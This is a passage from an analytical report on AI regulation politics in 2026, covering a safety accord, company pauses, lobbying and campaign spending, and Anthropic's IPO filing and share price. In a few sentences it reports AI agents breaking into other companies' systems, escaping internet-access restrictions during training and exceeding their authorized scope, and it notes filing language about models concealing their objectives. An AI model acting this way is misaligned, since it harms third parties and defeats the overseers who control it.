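According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and put an independent committee of the board in charge. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore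 choose a lenient auditor and an easy test.

Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new legal duty, though a company that falsely claimed to comply might be sued for deception. The accord also accepts that Congress may eventually turn its measures into law. That is a notable concession for opponents, because it means the administration and the companies consider outside audits feasible.

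Little of the accord had taken effect by early December. Officials met the companies on December 3 and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They are to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. That might be sensible if the auditors helped write the standards, but it would make the first audits hard to interpret.

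The White House statement, as CNA reports it, sets no date for embedding evaluators, so the earlier promise still depends on Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Yearly visits from an auditor would not fulfil that promise. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Her point applies to both voluntary and compulsory audits.

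Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report would be due around the start of February, shortly after the accord's last date.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

Sacks's claim that customers and courts punish unreliable models is the opponents' best argument here, and recent awards against Meta show how large the penalties can be. A New Mexico jury awarded the state $375 million in March over harm to children, and in August a judge added more than $500 million and ordered changes to Meta's products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing. The total exceeds the $500 million cost of the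 precaution in the example, so a company that expected to lose such a case every year would have reason to pay for the precaution. But New Mexico sued in 2023 over harms that had built up for years, and a warning that late would be of little use against a sudden catastrophe.

AI companies also stopped work several times in 2026, although no federal safety law required them to. The main sources are the companies' own announcements (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*) and news agency reports from September.

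| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks around August |
| OpenAI | Most other work in which its most capable models use tools | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
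| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given at the time |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | From November to at least January |

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports Sacks most clearly. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their files, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Anthropic's delay also supports him, because the company slowed down even though it had already dropped its promise to pause and Google kept releasing models.

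The other pauses are less reassuring, because most followed an incident instead of preventing one. The August pauses came after agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and on September 20 an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. So the first pause either did not address the weakness or did not last long enough. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had little means of checking either decision.

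Market pressure is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A customer will complain if an agent deletes his files, but he may not notice, or mind, if it finishes his work by using a stranger's password. OpenAI's July and September incidents happened during testing and training, when no customer was there to complain.

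## Lobbying and campaign records on both sides

If AI founders want regulation to shut out competitors, their companies should ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves and oppose rules that fall only on the largest developers. Lobbying disclosures, campaign filings and news reports about negotiations give some evidence on both points. They also cover the opponents of regulation, several of whom have a lot of money at stake.

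### What the companies have supported

A rule deserves suspicion if it would leave the company asking for it unaffected, burden small firms, restrict open-weight models or override stricter laws. The table applies these criteria to four federal proposals. It leaves out state bills on frontier safety, such as California's SB 1047 and SB 53, for which the companies' letters would be the best evidence.

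| Proposal | Supporter | Binds the supporter? | Spares small firms? | Restricts open-weight models? | Overrides stricter state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft of September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, unless they build a leading model | Unclear | Yes |
| Amodei's proposals of November 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Anthropic | Hardly | Mostly | Could slow the Chinese companies that make them | No |
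| One light national framework | Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president | Only lightly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The limits on chip exports best fit the charge that Anthropic wants to close the market, because they would cost it little. They fit a sincere fear of authoritarian governments equally well. Export controls have also hurt Anthropic, through the June order against two of its models.

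The Senate draft is more revealing, because OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about it. Stan reports that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself. A company that wanted any federal rule it could use against smaller rivals would have had little reason to complain that this one was too weak.

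OpenAI's support fits a different suspicion, that a large company would accept a mild federal law to escape stricter state ones. This is only a suspicion, because the draft would also have bound OpenAI and might have let the government block its models. Nobody had published the bill's text, so OpenAI may have been supporting one version while Anthropic worried about another.

The companies also disagreed over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Minkin, writing for the campaign group Issue One, says that large technology companies heavily backed it. Amodei opposed it. His opposition is evidence against the idea that he wanted to escape state rules, but it is consistent with David Sacks's view that Anthropic wants state rules because they damage start-ups. That view depends on whom the state laws bind, and the main ones on frontier safety bind frontier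 developers, including Anthropic.

### Lobbying totals

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Most of the 2025 figures in this table come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2026 figures are the sum of first-quarter amounts listed by the Tech Oversight Project, another campaign group, and second-quarter amounts from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Both of Anthropic's figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

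| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

In 2025 Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. If money alone decided what Congress does about AI, the companies that warn most about catastrophe would not control the outcome. But these totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. According to Axios, Meta's lobbyists worked mainly on children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tries to count only AI-related work and finds that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.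 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on all subjects that year, less than 5 percent of that sum, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

Spending rose again between July and September 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI set records of $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively. These amounts total $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. Figures for Nvidia's 2025 spending also vary, from $4.95 million to $6 million.

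The increase is poor evidence of a plan to capture a regulator. Anthropic had an obvious reason to talk to officials after the June order took two of its models offline, and OpenAI's latest model had also faced government delays. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the companies were trying to stop tougher regulation and influence the rules on data centers and model testing. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the newspaper that the lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. Her description is closer to the worry about weak rules in Kevin Wei's interviews than to the charge against Anthropic.

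The topics in the lobbying filings are more informative than the amounts spent. Between July and September, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, the AI provisions of a children's safety bill, and a bill that would make data center developers pay the electricity costs they cause. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, oversight of AI safety, tests of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

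The last of these subjects is relevant to Sacks's accusation that the companies want to form a cartel. OpenAI was asking for some protection from competition law, but the list of subjects does not show whether the company wanted more than permission to share safety information.

### Public praise and private requests

Lobbying damages a company's credibility most when it contradicts what the chief executive says in public. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. When Altman praises a future rule, people therefore have reason to ask what OpenAI is requesting from the officials who will write it.

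TIME's report is weaker evidence for the market-closure charge, though critics often treat the two charges as the same. Rules that are lighter for everybody also help OpenAI's competitors. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want a demanding law whose hardest requirements fell on someone else. The lobbying TIME described looks more like an ordinary firm trying to avoid a burden.

In March 2025, OpenAI also openly proposed that the government offer relief from regulation in return for cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Altman's 2023 Senate testimony had given a different impression of what his company wanted.

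Sacks makes a similar accusation against Anthropic when he asks whether Amodei knows what his lobbyists have been pushing for. One report about one Senate negotiation points the other way, saying Anthropic worried that the rules would be too soft. Anthropic's disclosures neither support nor refute the accusation, because a company can list a bill without stating what it wants changed.

Issue One says that Meta also lobbied privately to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the industry's influence, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is correct, it is a problem for opponents of regulation who want to rely on lawsuits instead, because one of the largest companies was trying to block those lawsuits as well.

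### Money in the midterms

Most of the money that the AI dispute brought into the 2026 elections went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the largest, Leading the Future, as generally opposed to AI regulation. The group says it wants a single national framework. Public First, its main opponent, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

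| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Money raised | At least $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the amounts raised, including that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and the results, but two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when it was published. Anthropic's $40 million is more than four times what it spent on federal lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026, so lobbying disclosures alone badly understate its political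 spending.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong about these two groups, since Public First spent more. His claim would be closer to the truth with Meta included. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

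The most direct contest over a frontier safety law was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had been the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The version he was then defending required AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents, and it banned the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future called it a "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" law that would help China win. The group spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June.

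Bores's defeat may have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the candidate with less outside money from these groups won, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race.

The money on Bores's side also bears on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic paid for about half of a campaign fund that defended Bores, who wrote a law binding Anthropic. That is hard to explain with the simplest version of the capture story. A critic could answer that Anthropic already writes safety plans and would lose little from a law that made others write them, and that $40 million is trivial for a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its share offering. Both points are fair, and they make the spending weak evidence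 of sincere belief. Still, the law's duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, not on the typical start-up.

Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with the claim that leading AI companies want regulation to protect their position. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. Brockman is president of OpenAI, one of the two companies that Sacks calls a duopoly. If strict federal rules would protect that duopoly, his donations went against OpenAI's interests. These were personal gifts, and OpenAI's official position may differ from his. He may also have expected a light national framework to serve OpenAI better than either strict rules or none.

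Leading the Future does not oppose every legislator who writes AI rules. It supported Jay Obernolte in his June 2 primary and praised "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Seven weeks after the primary, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill's ceiling on some state laws would have given the group part of what it wants. The rewritten version with a floor would not, so the group's reaction to that version will better show whether it wants a national standard or weaker rules.

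The number of winners is a weak measure of either group's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Several of Leading the Future's riskier candidates lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Estimates of what its network and a closely linked group spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

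Public First backed winning candidates including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. The group sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But Democrats won in many places that year for reasons unrelated to AI, so these victories are not clear evidence that voters were rewarding the candidates' position on it.

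### What the opponents stand to gain

The same scrutiny applies to people who say AI needs no new rules. Sacks, who accuses Amodei of seeking profit through regulation, is an investor himself. Issue One says he sold some prominent holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that filings show he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. It argues that these companies would benefit from the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Sacks helped carry out.

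Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so nearly all of those investments must be in companies the FRONTIER Act would not regulate. His financial interest is therefore clearer in the fight over broad state laws than in the fight over frontier audits. He still has a financial interest in the audit fight, because companies that build products on frontier models want new models quickly and cheaply.

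Andreessen Horowitz has a similar interest on a larger scale. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies, according to Scripps News. The firm first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its two founders contributed $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Like the bootleggers in Andreessen's 2023 essay, investors who profit from the absence of rules can have sincere allies, in this case people who want limited government.

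Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so a law that slowed training would reduce its sales. Limits on exports to China reduce them more directly. The company spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. This sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the decision. Nvidia later said it had halted the shipments.

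Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models too, because anyone who runs one needs chips, which Nvidia sells. Charles Wilcox, who accuses Anthropic of "rigging the rules" in its own favour, praises Huang as a champion of open-weight models. Despite their companies' interests, Huang may be right about open models and Amodei about chip exports.

Meta was giving away its Llama models in 2023, and a ban on publishing model parameters would have ended that practice. In 2025 it set up two super PACs to support candidates friendly to AI. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars for state races, where electing such candidates could prevent strict state laws before Congress had to decide whether to override them.

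### What the records leave out

Companies can gain some of their most valuable influence without spending anything they must report. According to Issue One, Mark Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison received seats on a White House advisory council on AI, where a conversation could matter more than a year of paid lobbying. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Such contact may never appear in a lobbying disclosure.

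Donors can also be hard to trace. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state laws, but it does not have to name its donors. HR NEWS says the groups asking for tougher rules also have a transparency problem. Companies also pay trade associations such as CCIA, which can oppose a bill without any member publicly opposing it. Federal disclosures do not cover lobbying in Sacramento or Albany, where legislators wrote the strictest laws on frontier models.

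Even complete records would show what people wanted and paid for, but not why. In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He may have become more worried about AI after OpenAI's own agents attacked another company that summer, or decided that the donations were embarrassing OpenAI while it was under investigation, or that the group was wasting his money. Campaign finance filings would look the same in each case.

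## Market data and experiments on whether fear sells AI

If warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, a company would be expected to emphasize them when it asks investors for money. Anthropic asked investors for money on a record scale in the autumn of 2026. Its S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, came out on October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19.

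### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its rival SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's filing says that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

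Other passages in the filing are more specific. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. A flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News quotes the filing.

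The filing also describes Anthropic's safety positions as a commercial risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere. A reputation for caution can therefore lose business as well as win it, although this dispute arose from Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses, not from warnings about AI risk.

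Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, and tries to sound like a normal company. He thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot". He favours strict rules, so he may be quick to find the wording too mild. But a company trying to sell shares by frightening people would have been more likely to exaggerate the danger.

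The part on recursive self-improvement is more awkward for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of the business plan, because the filing claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if its models do not help to build their successors. A month later, Amodei asked for a legal limit on the same process. The two positions are compatible if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

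### Why lawyers list every risk

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document misstated or left out an important fact, even if the company did not mean to deceive them. They can recover at most the offer price, which totaled $81.3 billion for all the shares Anthropic first sold. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

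Adding a risk factor to a filing costs almost nothing by comparison. If leaving one out raised the chance of a $10 billion judgment by one in 100,000, the expected cost would be $100,000, far more than a lawyer would charge to write the paragraph. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings, cites earlier research that found that AI risk disclosures were widespread but often generic.

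Anthropic could hardly have left out extinction. Amodei's estimate of the chance of disaster and Jacob Coxon's resignation were already public, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had tried to draft the risk factor. A company whose founders privately thought the warnings were nonsense would have filed much the same sentence, so it is equally poor evidence that Anthropic's founders believe it and that they hoped it would impress investors. The admission that models conceal their objectives is better evidence, because it describes the current product, a court could check it, and it is unflattering to a company that sells itself on safety.

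### The half-year loss

The filing reports a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from notes whose value rose with Anthropic's share price. The loss therefore does not show that the company was spending cash quickly and might need a dramatic story to raise more.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and promises to repay it with 100 million shares, worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $150, it owes its lenders $15 billion in shares. Its accounts may then show a $5 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's loss was large because investors valued the company more highly than before. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months, and it still had $131 billion after raising $141 billion in total. Cash flow can exceed profit, for instance when customers pay in advance, but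 the company was not running out of money.

Anthropic's sales offer little support for the idea that fear attracts customers. Revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, reaching about $17 billion. Mowshowitz calls that slow for the company and blames models that customers disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Amodei's essay on swarms of agents appeared on September 12, less than three weeks before the quarter ended, so these figures could not show much of its effect on orders.

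### The share offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Investors had ordered about six times that many, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). About half of the institutional accounts got none, and individual investors got 15 percent of the shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that employees and others can still claim.

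The first-day rise of 17 percent was unremarkable. American offerings since 1980 have risen by an average of nearly 20 percent on their first day, according to Ritter's statistics. Anthropic's first-day gain went to people who had bought at $83, not to the company, which would have raised about $13.9 billion more by selling the same shares at the closing price.

The price then moved a lot. In *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, Dina (2026) describes the second day's fall as part of a wider sell-off in AI shares. The later prices in this table come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

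| Date | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 (offer) | |
| November 19 | $97.17 (close) | The Nasdaq 100 index fell just over 2 percent |
| November 25 | $73.85 (lowest) | |
| November 27 | $91.88 (close) | |
| November 30 | $106.45 (close) | Anthropic delayed its next training run and published research on breaking encryption; the index firm MSCI added the shares; an analyst forecast strong growth |
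| December 3 | $121.04 (close) | Eight technology companies backed a faster move to stronger encryption |
| December 4 | $126.00 (close) | OpenAI had reportedly missed its revenue targets |

In the four trading days after the debut, the shares lost up to 24 percent, though Anthropic had not withdrawn any of its warnings. Other factors can easily outweigh any effect the warnings have on the price.

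Amodei announced the delay before trading began on November 30, and the shares opened about 7 percent higher and ended the day up 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors liked the delay, David Sacks was right that slowing down can be good business, and the delay is a weaker sign of sincerity than it seemed. But nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay, because MSCI's decision forced index funds to buy the shares on the same day and, according to Nolan, there were rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

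The 8.3 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on December 3 comes closest to showing that fear raises share prices. Anthropic's research suggested that AI was making progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption, and the National Security Agency then urged a quicker switch to codes that quantum computers cannot break. *Anthropic Aktie* says that investors came to see Anthropic as a symbol of how powerful AI is. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* adds that the attention could make the company more appealing to businesses and governments. But the research showed AI's ability as well as its danger, and an equally difficult but harmless result might have had the same effect.

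### What investors were paying for

A successful offering after months of warnings does not show that the warnings raised the price. To show that, we would need to know what investors would have paid if Amodei had kept quiet. They also had ordinary reasons to buy, since revenue was growing fast, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI according to The Irish Times, and no other company that mainly develops AI models had listed. The data firm PitchBook valued the shares at $79. If it used ordinary financial forecasts, its valuation suggests that fear added little to the offer price of $83.

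SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and it ended its first day of trading with a higher valuation than Anthropic. SpaceX listed its risks in less than half as many pages as Anthropic did, but its business also includes rockets.

Investors and analysts disagree about whether talk of danger helps sell AI. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. He said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilization does not come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported that some of his peers feared the talk would backfire, because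 the White House might take a stake in the company going public. These opinions date from September, before anyone could buy the shares.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful version of the claim that fear sells AI. Serazio, a professor of communication, grants that the warnings may be sincere but argues that they still advertise the product, because a technology that could end civilization should also be able to answer e-mail. But in more than seventy AI commercials he found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that advertisers think usefulness sells. The warnings might still work as free publicity, but a company that had found that fear increases sales would presumably use it in its commercials.

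The share price is also a poor measure of how likely investors think extinction is. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) observes that shareholders will enjoy their gains if the warnings are exaggerated, and that nobody will be alive to regret buying if they are right. Suppose a share is worth $120 if nothing goes wrong, and there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. An investor choosing between cash and the share should still pay $120, because cash would also be worthless if everyone died. A 20 percent chance that a new law makes only Anthropic's shares worthless would lower the price to $96, because cash would keep its value. Investors who ignore the risk of extinction may therefore care a good deal about regulation.

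*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests another way fear could raise share prices. People who expect AI to take their jobs may buy AI shares as insurance, since those shares should do well if that happens. In the paper's model, a 1 percent chance of such an upheaval roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares. A frightening forecast could therefore make Anthropic more valuable without improving anyone's opinion of Claude. But it should also raise the value of competitors that issue no warnings, so this effect gives a founder no special reason to issue one.

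### Event studies

Economists usually test such claims with an event study, which compares how a share price moved around an announcement with how it would have been expected to move otherwise. Nobody seems to have published a sound one on AI risk warnings. Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days by December 4, and OpenAI's were still private.

The closest studies address different questions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined other companies' shares around three pieces of news in early 2026, including an Anthropic announcement. On February 24, shares fell most at companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. But trading in the comparison companies' shares also roughly doubled, so something other than AI may have been moving the market. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory, and it covers news about AI's capabilities rather than warnings about its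 risks.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk, then tested whether shares that move with each type of news earn unusual returns. Only the type labelled misinformation had a reliable effect, of about half a percent a month. Coverage of that type peaked with events such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen thinks it really tracks how clear AI policy is. This fits the view that investors watch regulation more closely than catastrophe. The study cannot confirm that view, because Shen could not get a usable measure of news about AI safety failures from the articles, which also end before the warnings of 2026.

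A better study would fix a list of dated warnings from the leaders of publicly traded AI companies before anyone looked at the share prices. It would exclude warnings that came with a new model or a research result. For each remaining warning, it would subtract the expected change in the company's share price from the actual change. If a company's shares normally rise 1.5 percent when AI shares rise 1 percent, and AI shares rise 3 percent on the day of a warning, the expected rise is 4.5 percent. If the company's shares actually rise 6 percent, the remaining 1.5 percentage points might be due to the warning.

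One such day would not be enough to prove an effect. If the unexplained part of the daily movement typically varies by 5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 45 warnings to distinguish an average effect of 1.5 percent from chance. The researcher would also need to test placebo dates, ordinary days treated as though a warning had occurred, to see how often the method finds an effect where there is none. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses this check in its study of bond yields around the release of AI models. The researcher would also have to exclude dates with other causes of movement, such as December 15, when early shareholders become free to sell up to 303 million Anthropic shares.

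Other companies' share prices would help separate the explanations. If warnings advertise a product, the company that issues them should gain more than its rivals. If warnings create demand for protection, security firms should gain as well. If they make strict laws more likely, every frontier developer should lose. If investors expect those laws to shut out competitors, the largest developers should gain and smaller ones should lose.

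### Experiments with warnings

Warnings can sometimes attract people. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found in "Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit" (1996) that labels warning of violence increased people's interest in watching television programmes. This is the best-known experimental support for the idea that danger makes products more appealing, but it applies poorly to AI. Violence is part of what viewers of a violent film want, and they lose an evening at most, whereas a bank does not want the software it buys to be dangerous.

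A study of ordinary products seems more relevant. In "Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time" (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope found that a warning made people less willing to buy a product they would receive soon, but could make them more willing to buy one they would receive much later. They argue that the danger feels remote after a delay, while the impression of an honest seller remains. If this applies to AI, a warning should help sell a model still in development more than one already on sale. It would also work more by building trust in the company than by inspiring awe at its technology.

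No published experiment seems to have tested whether a founder's warning makes buyers think an AI model is more capable or pay more for it. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give several hundred managers the same description of a model and randomly add a claim about its ability, a warning about its danger, both or neither. Each manager would then divide a real budget between this model and a competitor. Half of them could try the model first, which should weaken the warning's effect if buyers had only been using it to guess at quality. Asking the same managers whether they support a federal audit would also test whether warnings build support for regulation.

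The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a much weaker test of persuasion. The organisers surveyed the audience before and after a public book talk in March 2026. The questions covered the size of the risk and the priority it deserved, but not buying AI. People who spend an evening on the subject are unusual. There was also no similar group that missed the talk, so it is hard to know what caused any change.

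### Whether extinction stories distract people

The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms has been better tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

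The samples were large enough to take the absence of an effect seriously. With about 1,000 people in each group, an experiment has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as one-eighth of a standard deviation. If extinction headlines greatly reduced other worries, these experiments would probably have detected it.

The experiments measured what people say they worry about just after reading a few headlines, and people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software. But hearing time and newspaper space are limited, so extinction could still displace other subjects there even if no individual cares any less about them. To test that, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and articles before and after a prominent warning, and compare AI with a technology that nobody had warned about.

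## Surveys, resignations and warnings from outside the companies

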